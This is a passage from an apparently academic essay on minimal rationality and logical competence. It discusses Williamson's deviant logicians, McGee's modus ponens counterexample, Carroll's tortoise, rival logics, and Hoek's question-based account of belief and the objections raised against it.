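If you own no yachts, it would be odd to say that every yacht you own is blue, but standard logic counts the statement as true because you own no yacht of any other colour. Williamson's character Peter thinks instead that "every F is G" is true only if there is at least one F. He also believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes, and therefore no vixens, so he concludes that "Every vixen is a vixen" is false.

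Stephen has ordinary beliefs about foxes, but he thinks that a statement applying a vague word to a borderline case is neither true nor false. Foxes descended from animals that weren't foxes, so suppose that one of their female ancestors was a borderline fox. On Stephen's theory, "she is a vixen" and "she isn't a vixen" are both neither true nor false. Suppose he also takes "if she is a vixen, she is a vixen" to mean that either she isn't a vixen or she is. Since both halves are neither true nor false, he says the same of the whole. But the whole is an instance of the claim that every vixen is a vixen, and he doesn't accept a general claim when one of its instances isn't true.

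A defender of the principle would have to say that these men don't understand the sentence, and "every" is the only word they could plausibly have misunderstood. But Williamson asks us to imagine that both are native speakers who have published articles on the logic of "every" and insist that they mean by it what everyone else means. He describes them as "thoroughly competent in their native language, a bit odd in some of their views". If a guard tells Peter that every seat on the train is taken, Peter won't look for a seat. If standard logic is right, Peter has a false theory about "every", but people can use a word correctly while holding a false theory about it, just as they can speak grammatically while believing false things about grammar.

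Peter is a bigger problem for Vanderveken than Stephen is. Stephen only withholds belief from a logical truth, which violates the positive requirement. Peter believes its negation, so by standard logic he also believes a contradiction. Neither of them is a problem for Cherniak. Peter rejects the sentence because he inferred that it is false from his views about "every" and about foxes. His premises are bad, but he couldn't have reached that conclusion from them without being able to reason.

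### An election and an apple

Williamson also has a real example. Philosophers often say that nobody understands "if" unless she accepts modus ponens. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee published what he took to be counterexamples to it. One concerns the American presidential election of 1980. Shortly before the vote, polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan far ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe two things:

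- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.

It follows by modus ponens that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But people had no reason to believe that, because the candidate who might beat Reagan was Carter. Small doubts about the premises don't explain the result, since people could be confident of both premises together.

Most logicians think that modus ponens is valid and that something else is wrong with McGee's example. If they are right, McGee is wrong about modus ponens, but nobody thinks he fails to understand the word "if".

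His doubts are narrow, though. The conclusion about Anderson is itself an "if" sentence, and the handout quotes Williamson as saying that McGee's other examples are similar. These examples give no reason to doubt the step from "if it rains, the dam will break" and "it is raining" to "the dam will break". Someone who understood both premises and rejected that conclusion while standing below the dam would be much harder to make sense of than McGee.

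The step from "Mary ate the apple and the pear" to "Mary ate the apple" is even simpler, but a theory of vagueness could lead a logician to reject it too. Williamson describes a logician called Simon who is willing to assent to statements that are neither true nor false. Someone with this policy might also think that a statement is neither true nor false whenever any part of it is. If Tom is a borderline case of baldness, that person would assent to "whales are fish and Tom is bald", because the whole is neither true nor false. But they wouldn't assent to "whales are fish", because it is false.

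Paul Boghossian, Williamson's main opponent here, argued in *Williamson on the A Priori and the Analytic* (2010) that Simon, the imaginary logician, isn't an intelligible counterexample. One ground for this is that Simon doesn't seem to assent to these statements *as true*. Asked only about truth, he agrees with everyone else that whenever "A and B" is true, A is true, so his unusual policy about when to say yes makes him look more deviant than he is.

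### What Vanna forgot

Boghossian (2020), in *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, defends a link between understanding and inference that allows for experts whose theories lead them to reject a simple inference. He uses Christopher Peacocke's idea that someone who has the concept *and* must find the step from "A and B" to A *primitively compelling*. This means that the step seems right to her on its own, without her deriving it from other beliefs. She can still reject it if a theory has persuaded her that it sometimes fails. Her disposition to accept the step can remain even when she doesn't act on it, just as, in Williamson's comparison, a prisoner in handcuffs may be disposed to hit out but unable to do so.

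Williamson replies that dispositions fade. He imagines an expert who has rejected the step for so long that it no longer tempts her, though she remembers when it did, knows what others will infer, and can explain why she thinks they are mistaken. She feels like someone who has struggled free of the prejudices she grew up with. In a later reply, *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (2020), he compares her to a mathematics student who gradually stops being tempted by a certain kind of mistake.

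Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, calls this expert Vanna and describes her decline in two stages. At first she understands perfectly well why people think that Mary must have eaten the apple. She finds it hard to see how Mary could have eaten both fruits without eating the apple, but she thinks the inference has problems in some remote area, such as quantum mechanics. She still finds the inference primitively compelling, so she is no counterexample. Later she sees nothing in its favour and says she has no idea why anyone would accept it, apart from social training. Boghossian doubts that she still has our concept *and*, rather than a closely related one. Her expertise doesn't settle the matter. He points out that "simultaneous" expresses a different concept in special relativity from the one it used to express, and that saying so is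 no insult to Einstein.

Boghossian then argues that if Vanna's theories aren't what persuades us that she understands "and", Williamson should be able to describe someone without theories who also understands it and refuses the step. A child who is just learning the word might say that Mary ate the apple and the pear, deny that Mary ate the apple, and be unable to say why. Boghossian thinks that nobody could describe this child as having mastered "and", which seems right. Unlike Vanna, the child has no years of normal use behind her and can't predict what other people will infer, so nothing suggests that she ever learned how the word works.

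The dispute about Vanna matters less for minimal rationality than for the theory of concepts. Even if Boghossian is right that she has replaced *and* with a similar concept, she still has beliefs about apples, pears and Mary, and she presumably still eats when she is hungry. A condition on having a concept applies to every believer only if every believer has that concept, and nobody in this debate has argued that every believer must have *and*.

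### How far can the link be loosened?

*Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* calls a link between understanding and assent strict when a person understands a simple logical truth if and only if she assents to it, and presents this as only one way of tying understanding to knowledge. Boghossian proposes a looser link, a disposition that a theory can override. Crispin Wright would loosen it further.

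Wright (2023) holds in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori* that grasping a concept is roughly knowing what counts as using it properly, which doesn't require even a disposition to use it that way. For example, a historian may know exactly what people inferred when they called someone a "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans, and feel no inclination to infer any of it. Wright adds that people should follow the established use of shared words unless they have a reason not to, such as the historian's moral reason or McGee's logical one.

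Wright allows that the basic logical concepts may need a tighter connection with practice, a suggestion he credits to Boghossian in conversation. One reason to expect this is that, while the historian can give up "Boche" and go on thinking about Germans in other terms, someone who stopped drawing conclusions altogether would have nothing to replace them with. She might know which conclusions other people draw from "it is raining" and "if it rains, the dam will break", but she wouldn't conclude herself that the dam will break, so she would stay below it. Even predicting what other people will conclude takes some inference. So a person can probably give up any single pattern of inference, but not all of them at once.

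Another proposal requires an agent to get most simple cases right. Boghossian takes it from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who discussed what a child must do before we say she grasps how to continue a series of numbers by adding 2. If she has reliably gone from 2 to 4 to 6, a later slip doesn't matter much, but if she has never managed it, we would need a special explanation before saying that she grasps the rule. McGee, Peter and Stephen all meet this requirement, since they handle everyday sentences with "if" and "every" like everyone else. Each can also explain in detail why he departs from common opinion in the unusual case.

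Boghossian also considers that there may be several ways to master a word. Perhaps a person doesn't have to accept any particular inference with "and", as long as she accepts at least one cluster of them. Williamson objects that this wouldn't explain how a person can know any one of the truths involved without evidence. That is a problem for Boghossian's theory of knowledge, but not for an account of what having beliefs requires. Cherniak had already proposed that a believer must accept some inferences, but no particular one.

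People can also rely on others for part of their understanding. Suppose a man thinks that young male foxes are vixens too. Williamson points out that others could truly report that he thinks some vixens are male, and in doing so they treat him as using "vixen" with their meaning. So he seems able to reject "every vixen is a female fox" without having a private concept. One explanation is that he would accept correction from people who know more about foxes. But he can't rely on them for everything, because accepting the correction requires him to do at least some of the reasoning himself. He has to get from "vixens are always female" and "this fox is male" to "this isn't a vixen".

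Paolo Casalegno describes a different Mary, whose disability makes her incapable of any inference. Yet she says "the box is red and the book is blue" when, and only when, it is appropriate. Casalegno thinks we would naturally say that she means *and* by "and". Boghossian replies that she falls short of full mastery, and that it is hard to see how anyone could show an understanding of "if" just by describing what is in view. He also notes that Casalegno only replaces one required ability with another, since Mary must still be able to match her sentences to what she sees.

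If Mary makes no inferences, it isn't clear that she has any beliefs about the box. Remembering that she put her keys in a red box couldn't lead her to look for them in this one. She would fail to meet Cherniak's condition on action even if Casalegno is right about what her word means. An animal with no words might meet that condition.

### The tortoise's notebook

Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, published a short dialogue in 1895 in which a tortoise accepts every truth about logic that Achilles puts to him but won't draw a conclusion. They are discussing a triangle:

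- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles says that the tortoise must accept Z, because if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise asks him to write that down as a further premise, C, and accepts it, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that if A, B *and C* are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts this too, and has him write it down as D. When the narrator comes back months later, Achilles is still writing down premises.

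Each new premise is true, and the tortoise accepts them all. But a premise only gives him something else to reason from, and he doesn't reason from any of them. The same would happen if Achilles gave him a general law at the start. *Logical Non-cognitivism* lists several statements that express the validity of modus ponens. One is that if a conditional and its antecedent are both true, so is its consequent. The tortoise could accept this statement and agree that it applies to the triangle, but to get any further he would have to use modus ponens, and believing something about the rule is no substitute for using it.

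This is a serious problem for any account on which the minimum consists only of logical truths that an agent must accept, because an agent could accept all of them and still be as stuck as the tortoise. But an agent might need both the beliefs and the ability to use them. To show that the beliefs are unnecessary, we need an example of someone who reasons without having beliefs about logic. Wright mentions very young children and a dog from an ancient story about the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. The dog follows a scent to a place where the road divides into three. It sniffs at two of the roads, finds nothing, and runs down the third without sniffing. It seems to have ruled out two possibilities and acted on the one that remained.

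Children are a better example than the dog, which may have done something simpler, and nobody knows whether it existed. Following Wittgenstein, philosophers call an inference *blind* if the reasoner makes it without thinking about why it is a good one. Wright reports that Boghossian rejects the view that an inference can justify a conclusion only if the reasoner could tell by reflection that the premises are a good reason for it. A small child has no notion of a good reason, yet she can learn things by inference. If so, the logical part of minimal rationality may consist of abilities that an agent could have without believing any logical truth.

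Cherniak's conditions don't depend on how a reasoner gets these abilities. Boghossian's approach suggests that we get them by learning what words like "if" mean, but the tortoise seems to understand "if" and still doesn't draw the conclusion. *Solvitur Ambulando* concludes that theories that base inference on the meanings of logical words can't fully explain how people infer.

### Which logic?

If every agent must be able to reason, must they all use the same logic? Logicians who disagree about this provide a test, because they all plainly have beliefs. The table compares standard logic with intuitionist logic and with Priest's.

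| Step | Standard | Intuitionist | Priest's four-valued logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "A and B" to A | valid | valid | valid |
| From A to "A or B" | valid | valid | valid |
| From "A or B" and not-A to B | valid | valid | invalid |
| To "A or not A", from no premises | valid | invalid | invalid |
| From A and not-A to anything | valid | valid | invalid |

Intuitionists think that we may assert "A or B" only if we have a way to establish A or to establish B. We have no way to establish Goldbach's conjecture or its negation, so they don't assert that it is either true or not. They don't deny it either, because the denial leads to a contradiction even in their own logic. If "A or not A" were false, A couldn't be true, since that would make "A or not A" true. But then not-A would be true, which also makes "A or not A" true. So an intuitionist resembles Stephen more than Peter, because she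 withholds assent from a tautology of standard logic without believing its negation.

Priest's logic goes further, because it has no logical truths built only from "not", "and" and "or". Suppose that every simple statement is neither true nor false. By the rules of this logic, every statement built from them with these three words is then also neither, so no such statement is true in every case. This part of the logic still has valid inferences, as the first two rows of the table show. If Priest could be right about this, a shared minimum can't be a list of tautologies in these words, because there might not be any.

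Requiring only the inferences that all the rival logics allow would leave too few to be useful. The table has just two, and an agent that could make only those would never work out that the dam was going to break. Cherniak said that such valid but useless reasoning isn't enough for belief. The list could also get shorter, because a logician with a policy like Simon's rejects the first step in the table, and others may think of reasons to reject the second.

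The rivals agree much more about particular cases than about general rules. Priest rejects the step that Chrysippus' dog seems to have made, because "A or B" and not-A can both be true when B isn't. By his own rules, though, this can happen only if A is both true and false. He has no reason to think that the scent both did and didn't go down the first road, so he can reason about it like the dog. An intuitionist will accept that 91 is either prime or not, because anyone can check (it is 7 times 13). McGee can use modus ponens to reason about rain and dams. All of them would reason alike about whether the pharmacy is shut on a Sunday afternoon, and all of them reject the claim that everything is true.

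Quine might say that these logicians don't really disagree, because each means something different by "or" and "not". This is fairly plausible for the intuitionist, who explains "or" in terms of what we can establish. She would then no longer be a counterexample to Vanderveken's claim, because she wouldn't be withholding belief from the tautology he has in mind. But his claim would also be weaker, because if every change of logic is a change of concepts, agents who respect the meanings of their own words needn't have any logic in common.

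So the best candidate for a shared minimum is the ability to draw useful conclusions in simple cases, where nothing seems to be both true and false, or neither true nor false. But agreement among logicians is only modest evidence that every possible agent must have this ability, because logicians are all human, and all of them could rule out alternatives and act on what was left long before they had a theory of "or".

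## How can an agent see the obvious consequences of its beliefs but not all of them?

Someone who believes that tigers and zebras are striped surely believes that tigers are striped, but someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic doesn't believe every theorem. These two judgements are harder to reconcile than they seem, because each theorem follows from the axioms by a chain of steps, and a patient logician can make every step easy. If an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs by one easy step, it also believes what follows by two, and so on up to the theorem.

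Cherniak avoids this problem by requiring an agent to make only "some" of the useful inferences. But people have more definite expectations of one another. In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Daniel Hoek tries to specify which consequences of its beliefs every minimally rational agent sees (the *direct consequences*) and which conflicts every such agent avoids (the *blatant inconsistencies*). He begins with two traditional principles about belief. One removes the distinction between direct consequences and other consequences, and the other removes the distinction between blatant inconsistencies and other inconsistencies.

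### Thirteen cartons and a free Wednesday

Joe believes that a box contains exactly 13 cartons of a dozen eggs each and nothing else. He hasn't done the multiplication, so he doesn't believe that it contains exactly 156 eggs. Call the first claim P and the second Q, and suppose that belief obeys two rules:

- *Equivalence:* whoever believes something also believes anything that is true in exactly the same possible worlds.
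- *Conjuncts:* whoever believes "A and B" believes A and believes B.

Since 13 × 12 = 156, Q is true in every world where P is, so "P and Q" is true in exactly the same worlds as P. Joe believes P, so by the first rule he believes "P and Q", and by the second he believes Q. The same argument works whenever one claim follows from another, so Joe believes every consequence of each of his beliefs.

To avoid this, we have to drop one of the rules. Hoek drops equivalence and keeps the rule about conjuncts, because hardly any inference could be easier than the one from tigers and zebras to tigers. The rule about conjuncts is also safe to repeat. Small efforts add up over a long chain of inferences, but these steps take no effort however many there are, and the conjuncts of a conjunct were already conjuncts of the original belief. He wants all direct consequences to work this way, so that the direct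 consequences of a direct consequence are already direct consequences of the original belief.

The other collapse concerns several beliefs at once. Joe knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that the party is on Wednesday evening, but he hasn't connected the two. When someone asks if he is free on Wednesday evening, he looks in his diary, finds nothing and concludes that he is. His three beliefs now conflict, but he hasn't noticed. He does not believe, as a single thought, that he is free on Wednesday evening and has to be at Sarah's party then. If people always conjoined their beliefs, as Vanderveken's agents do, he would believe this.

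If P₁, …, Pₙ can't all be true, then "P₁ and … and Pₙ" is a contradiction. So an agent who conjoins all its beliefs and never believes a contradiction must be perfectly consistent. Hoek concludes that adjunction can't hold without restriction. But we can't drop it altogether. When a man is sure that his coat is red all over, we assume that he isn't also sure that it is blue all over, and we would have no reason to assume this if he never conjoined his beliefs.

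### Counting steps

One way to avoid both collapses is to treat beliefs as sentences in the head, or as something with the same structure, and to limit an agent's reasoning, for example by restricting the rules it uses, the length of the sentences or the number of steps. Joe's belief about cartons and the missing belief about eggs are then different sentences, and he needs several steps to get from one to the other. Jago's proposal to credit people with δ steps of reasoning worked this way. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, also want to describe agents who are competent at logic without being omniscient, and Hoek places their account in the same family.

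His first complaint about the family is that it gives no guidance on which consequences count as obvious. Does an agent who believes "P or Q" automatically believe "Q or P"? Does one who believes P and "if P then Q" automatically believe Q? This won't trouble Cherniak, who leaves that to psychology. The second complaint is more serious. Anyone who believes that it is 8:30 pm believes that it is evening, but nothing in the form of the two sentences connects them. If obvious consequences depend on what a belief is about, a list of rules for manipulating sentences will miss many of them.

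### Worlds with hidden contradictions

Another way is to add Hintikka's impossible worlds, but only those whose contradictions are hard to see. Bjerring (2010), in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces*, illustrates the difference with two bets. He has excellent reasons to believe Fermat's Last Theorem, but he would refuse to stake his laptop and all its contents to win a penny if the theorem is true. He would happily accept any bet that pays a penny if his bicycle isn't both red and blue all over. So a world where the theorem fails remains open for him in a way that a world where his bicycle is both red and blue all over doesn't.

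Bjerring (2013), in *Impossible worlds and logical omniscience*, proves that, under certain standard conditions, a model cannot admit the first kind of world without the second. Any such model describes either logically omniscient agents or "extremely non-ideal" ones, who can't manage even elementary logic.

Suppose we admit only worlds that contain the easy consequences of whatever they contain, and consider the customer who thought that six times 17 was 112. In an impossible world where her sum is right and the rest of arithmetic is normal, six times 10 is 60 and six times 7 is 42, so six times 17 is also 102. The world therefore contains the claim that 102 is 112, which is blatantly impossible, so we have to exclude it. The same happens to any other world with a hidden contradiction, because a chain of easy steps makes the contradiction explicit. Only possible worlds are left, and the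 customer is omniscient again. If we instead admit worlds that lack some easy consequences, we also allow agents who fail to draw them.

### A failure that nobody can locate

Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, accepts that some of the worlds must lack easy consequences, and tries to explain why we never find a rational person missing one. If a woman knows the premises of a proof but not its conclusion, and every step of the proof is trivial, her knowledge must stop at some step. But whichever step we pick, we accuse her of failing to know something that follows trivially from what she knows.

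He compares this to guests at a party taking sweets from a box. A guest who takes three isn't greedy and one who takes a thousand is, but nobody can say which sweet makes the difference. He argues that it is likewise never *determinate* that someone fails to know a trivial consequence of what she determinately knows. Either she knows it, or it is indeterminate whether she does. He focuses on knowledge but says almost all of this applies to belief too.

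His formal model ranks worlds by how well they hide their contradictions. A world's rank is the size of the shortest proof that it is contradictory, counted roughly in lines. A world that openly affirms and denies the same thing has rank 1, and consistent worlds have infinite rank. Suppose we decide that worlds of rank *n* or below are too blatantly impossible for anyone to take seriously. A conclusion is then trivial if any world that affirmed the premises and denied the conclusion would have rank *n* or below. For some familiar inferences, Jago gives the lowest value of *n* that makes them trivial:

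| Inference | Lowest *n* |
|---|---|
| From "A and B" to A | 2 |
| From A and "if A then B" to B | 3 |
| From "A or B" and not-A to B | 4 |
| From "if A then B" and not-B to not-A | 5 |
| From "not both A and B" to "not-A or not-B" | 7 |

On this measure, two trivial inferences can combine into one that isn't trivial. Proving "R and S" from "P and (Q and (R and S))" takes three lines, and proving S from "R and S" takes two. Proving S from "P and (Q and (R and S))" takes four. If *n* is 3, the first two inferences are trivial but the third isn't.

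Suppose the woman determinately knows some premises, and a conclusion follows trivially from them. No world open to her makes the conclusion false, because such a world would be too blatantly impossible. Some may leave it neither true nor false, and then she doesn't know it. But Jago holds that it is indeterminate which worlds are open to her, and one legitimate way of settling this excludes the worlds where the conclusion is neither true nor false. She then knows the conclusion, so it is never determinate that she doesn't.

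This is convincing for long proofs, where the failure could be anywhere, but less so for the woman who set out for the pharmacy at two on a Sunday. She needed only a step or two of reasoning to conclude that the pharmacy was shut, and it seems plain that she didn't believe it was. Jago counts someone as implicitly believing something if she would agree to it when asked, provided she was sincere and attentive. The woman would certainly have agreed that the pharmacy was shut. But the question would have made her put her beliefs together, so her answer would be poor evidence of what she believed before.

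### Nassau Street

David Lewis once thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained in 1982 that his beliefs had been "broken into (overlapping) fragments", and that he acted on different fragments in different situations. This is the fragmentation theory of belief. In Stalnaker's version, a person can be in two stable states of belief at once, each of which explains what she does in a different kind of situation. She believes something if it is true according to at least one of them.

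The theory handles Joe's diary well. One system of belief contains the party, another contains the free evening, and no system contains both. The theory doesn't help with the eggs, because each system is a set of possible worlds, so a system that contains one belief still contains every belief equivalent to it. Whichever system contains the 13 cartons also contains the 156 eggs.

Mathematics makes the same problem worse. Jago points out that someone attempting a proof may have written all her premises on one page, where she can hardly be keeping them in separate systems. If she goes on to believe their conjunction, the theory implies that she believes everything that follows from it. Reasoning would then consist only of joining premises together. One standard version of arithmetic has nine axioms, which can be joined in eight steps. Hoek notes that those eight steps would be enough to prove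 both that the order of multiplication doesn't matter and Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove.

He also objects that one system can contain P while another contains not-P. If that is normal, we can't infer that someone who believes P doesn't also believe not-P. A defender could stipulate that any two systems must be consistent, but there is no obvious reason to choose two rather than four or five.

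The cases of opposed beliefs suggest that this freedom is not always a fault. The traveller who remembers one thing about the Sunday ferry and has heard the opposite from her neighbour seems ordinary, and the theory describes her well. But the theory also allows someone to have opposed beliefs about everything she has to decide, and such a person would be as hard to predict as the fully credulous reasoner.

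### Beliefs as answers to questions

Hoek's account builds on work by Seth Yalcin and others, who hold that people believe things only as answers to questions. Someone can believe that Paul is going to Paris next week as an answer to the question of where he is going, or of when he is going to Paris. These are different beliefs, even though they are true in the same possible worlds.

Let Ω be the set of all possible worlds. A question Q divides Ω into cells, one for each complete answer, so that every world is in exactly one cell. A partial answer leaves more than one cell open. In general, an answer A is any set of cells, and a belief is a pair ⟨Q, A⟩. A question R is *part* of Q when every R-cell is made up of whole Q-cells, so that a complete answer to Q always settles R. What month it is, for example, is part of what date it is. A minimally rational agent must satisfy two conditions:

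- *Harmonic Parts:* if an agent has beliefs about Q, then for every part R of Q, it believes all and only those answers to R that its beliefs about Q entail.
- *Non-Absurdity:* the agent doesn't believe ⟨{Ω}, ∅⟩.

The trivial question {Ω} has only one cell and is part of every other question. The answer ∅ rules out that cell, so an agent that believed it would think that the world isn't any way at all. An agent whose beliefs about some question contradicted each other would have ruled out all of that question's cells, and by Harmonic Parts it would also have to believe the answer ∅ to {Ω}.

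Joe's eggs show how the conditions work. To keep the numbers small, suppose that the box must contain either 13 or 26 cartons, that every carton holds 6 eggs or every carton holds 12, and that there are no loose eggs. The question of how many cartons there are and how many eggs each one holds has four cells:

| | 6 eggs per carton | 12 eggs per carton |
|---|---|---|
| **13 cartons** | 78 eggs | 156 eggs |
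| **26 cartons** | 156 eggs | 312 eggs |

Call this question Q. The number of cartons is a part of Q with two cells, which are the rows of the table. The size of the cartons is another part, and its cells are the columns. The total number of eggs is a part with three cells, because two of the arrangements give 156.

Suppose Joe has separate beliefs about the two smaller questions. He believes that there are 13 cartons and that cartons hold 12 eggs. Neither question contains the question of how many eggs there are in all, so he needn't have a view about the total. Now suppose he forms a view on Q itself. By Harmonic Parts, that view must rule out the bottom row, because he believes there are 13 cartons, and the left-hand column, because he believes they hold 12 eggs each. Only the top right cell is left, so he must also believe that there are 156 eggs.

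So Hoek can explain why Joe doesn't know the total only if Joe hasn't yet combined what he knows about the cartons. Once Joe pictures 13 cartons of a dozen eggs as one of the four arrangements, Hoek's account implies that he knows the total, whether or not he can multiply.

### Which tautologies must Joe accept?

Every question is part of itself, and any belief about Q entails that one of Q's cells is correct. So anyone who has a view on a question also accepts its *tautologous answer*, which rules out none of its cells. Even if Joe's view on Q is just that there are 13 cartons, he also believes that the box is in one of the four arrangements.

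This means that Hoek's minimum depends on which questions an agent has a view on, much as Vanderveken's depends on which concepts it has grasped. On Hoek's account, someone who has never considered whether emus can fly needn't believe the tautology that they either can or can't, even if she knows what emus are and could think of it.

This helps with the host who has to seat 40 guests at three tables. The question of who sits where has 3⁴⁰ cells, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, one for each way of assigning guests to tables. If no seating plan satisfies her list, "no plan works" is true in every cell, so it is the tautologous answer. If she had a view on the question, she would therefore know that the dinner was impossible. But she would have to distinguish the cells to form a view, and Hoek can say that there are too many for her to do so. Vanderveken can't give this explanation, because the host already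 has all the concepts.

The account also defines "direct consequence" and "blatant inconsistency". Each belief answers a question, and its direct consequences are its *parts*, the answers it entails to parts of that question. Two beliefs are blatantly inconsistent when they give conflicting answers to a question that is part of both their questions. If someone believes that Jill and Jack are over 21, she can't also believe that Jane and Jill are under 18, because the two beliefs give conflicting answers about Jill's age. Joe's three beliefs about Wednesday answer separate questions, so he can hold them all until he puts them together.

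The teacher with the ring of 26 notes about which child was taller also meets the conditions. Any two neighbouring notes share a child, but neither gives that child's height, so they can't conflict. Hoek's account handles this case better than Vanderveken's. He compares a smaller ring of this kind to an Escher print, where every part of the building looks possible but the whole isn't.

The account handles the ferry traveller less well. Whether the ferry runs on Sundays is a single question, and she has answered it both yes and no. According to Hoek, directly opposed systems of belief may exist in people with split brains or dissociative personalities, who probably fall short even of minimal rationality. It seems much too strong to say the same of the traveller, who has only listened to her neighbour. The account also cannot represent Graham Priest's belief about the doorway, since no cell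 contains a world where he is both in the room and not in it.

### What a tautology is good for

On Vanderveken's account, the host's belief in a complicated tautology made no difference to what she did. On Hoek's account, believing a tautology can make a difference. A puzzle that the psychologists Toplak and Stanovich used in 2002 illustrates this. Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married one?

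Of the people asked, 86 per cent said there wasn't enough information to tell. But Kate is either married or not. If she is, Jack, who is unmarried, is looking at a married person. If she isn't, she is an unmarried person looking at George. The answer is yes in both cases.

In Hoek's terms, the participants had a view about who was looking at whom and about whether Jack and George were married. Someone who has combined all of that still hasn't distinguished the worlds where Kate is married from those where she isn't. Once she does, the answer to the puzzle is part of what she believes. She has gained no information, because all she has added is that Kate is married or isn't. He models much of deductive reasoning in this way, as posing a question and thereby coming to accept its tautologous answer. (He doesn't think it covers everything. A proof that starts by supposing something false needs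 more.)

Reasoning can then fail for three reasons. First, the agent may lack a concept that the question requires. In one of Stalnaker's examples, King William III believed that England could avoid war with France, but he couldn't wonder whether it could avoid nuclear war, because he had no idea what that was. Second, the question may be too big, as the host's is. Third, the agent may not ask a question it could easily ask. Toplak and Stanovich's participants didn't ask about Kate, either because they didn't think of it or because they didn't expect it to help.

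The tautology about Kate helps only because it automatically combines with everything else the person believes about the three people. Lewis Carroll's tortoise could accept it and still conclude nothing. Harmonic Parts provides the ability to infer, with the tautology as a premise.

### Juliet at the telephone

*Questions in Action* (Hoek 2022) derives the requirement that an agent's beliefs satisfy Harmonic Parts from a principle about how beliefs guide choices. The paper's main example is Juliet, who comes home to find a note about an upset caller. Only the last four digits of the caller's number, 6300, are legible. She recognizes the number as Romeo's and rushes to his house. He isn't there, so she goes to a phone booth, dials 212-529 and realizes that she can't remember the last four digits.

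If a belief is a disposition to act on some information, it is hard to say whether Juliet believes that Romeo's number ends in 6300. She acted on that information at home but not in the booth. Hoek answers that the two choices raise different questions. At home she had to know whose number ends in 6300, and in the booth she had to know the last four digits of Romeo's number.

A choice *raises* a question if a complete answer to the question would settle how well each option would turn out. For example, a guest's choice of wine for a dinner raises the question of what the hosts are cooking. Believing A in answer to Q means being disposed, whenever a choice raises Q, to avoid any option that some alternative beats in every world where A is true.

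Suppose that question R is part of question Q. A complete answer to Q also settles R, so any choice that raises R raises Q as well. Someone who acts on her view about Q will therefore act on it in choices that raise R, just as if she believed the matching answer to R. If anyone who behaves in all respects as if she believed something, and does so because of her beliefs, really does believe it, then she believes everything about R that her view on Q entails. This is half of Harmonic Parts. The other half comes from a similar argument about bets. Someone whose views on Q left open what she had ruled out about R would sometimes choose badly by her own standards if she faced both choices together.

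Like Cherniak's argument, this one assumes that beliefs must make a difference to action, but its conclusion is much stronger. If the argument works, Harmonic Parts is a constitutive constraint on belief, so nobody could break it, even occasionally.

Hoek also uses the theory to explain a finding by Kahneman and Frederick. They asked one group of students at the University of Arizona how many murders there were in Detroit in a year, and another group how many there were in Michigan. The median answers were 200 for the city and 100 for the state that contains it. Hoek imagines a student who knows the figure for Detroit but doesn't think of Detroit when asked about Michigan. The two questions have no part in common, so she can give both answers. The explanation is plausible, but different students answered the two questions, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone believed both answers.

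### What Chip must know about 107

In *Idle Questions*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argue that this account brings back the problems it was meant to remove. In one example, Chip is reading the three-digit security code on his debit card, 107. When a bank teller asks for the code, he says "107" at once. By any normal standard, he has a belief about what the code is.

That question has a thousand cells, from 000 to 999. Whether the code is prime is part of it, because each of the thousand codes is either prime or not. So by Harmonic Parts, Chip can't believe that the code is 107 without also believing that it is prime and that it is the 28th prime. Many people would have to check even that 107 is prime. A thousand codes can be sorted into two groups in 2⁹⁹⁹ − 1 ways, so by reading his card, Chip has answered that many yes-or-no questions, or about 5 × 10³⁰⁰.

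Hoek could say that Chip only has a view on whether the code is 107. That smaller question doesn't include whether the code is prime, because a "no" would leave that open. But the teller asked what the code was, and Chip told her. If that isn't enough for having a view on her question, then, as Kipper and colleagues say, it becomes extremely difficult to believe anything in answer to a question with many possible answers. The example of Joe's eggs already raised this problem for a question with only four possible answers.

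The second objection concerns Juliet. In the phone booth, she seems to believe that Romeo's number starts with 212-529, as a partial answer to the question of what his number is. She also believes, from reading the note, that it ends in 6300. The question of whether it ends in 6300 is part of the question of what his number is. So her view on the whole number must include both beliefs, and she should be able to finish dialling.

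Harmonic Parts gives her the smaller belief even if her belief at home answered a different question, namely whose number ends in 6300, because a complete answer to that question also settles whether Romeo's does. Once she has any view about Romeo's last four digits, even the tautologous one, she must believe that they are 6300. Hoek would have to say that she has no view on that question while she is wondering what the digits are, even though posing a question was supposed to consist in accepting its tautologous answer.

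The third objection is that he distinguishes beliefs that are true in the same worlds only when they answer different questions. If they answer the same question, they are still one belief. So on his account, anyone who believes that a code is a three-digit prime also believes that it is on the complete list that starts with 101, 103 and 107.

Necessary truths make this worse. Since 107 is prime in every world, the question whether it is prime doesn't divide the worlds, so it is the trivial question {Ω}. Anyone who believes anything accepts the tautologous answer to that question, and so believes that 107 is prime. Anyone who thought that it wasn't would believe the absurd answer, which Non-Absurdity forbids. For the same reason, this model implies that the customer can't have thought that six times 17 is 112, whereas Hintikka's model implied that she believed everything.

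Kipper and colleagues consider three replies:

- Perhaps Chip believes that the code is prime but not that the *sentence* "the code is prime" is true. Yet if he were deciding whether to change his code to a prime number, he would be concerned with the number, and an English sentence about it would be beside the point.
- Perhaps there are impossible worlds where the code is 107 and isn't prime. But then there are also impossible worlds where it is 5 July and isn't July, so the month is no longer part of the date, and hardly anything is a direct consequence of anything else.
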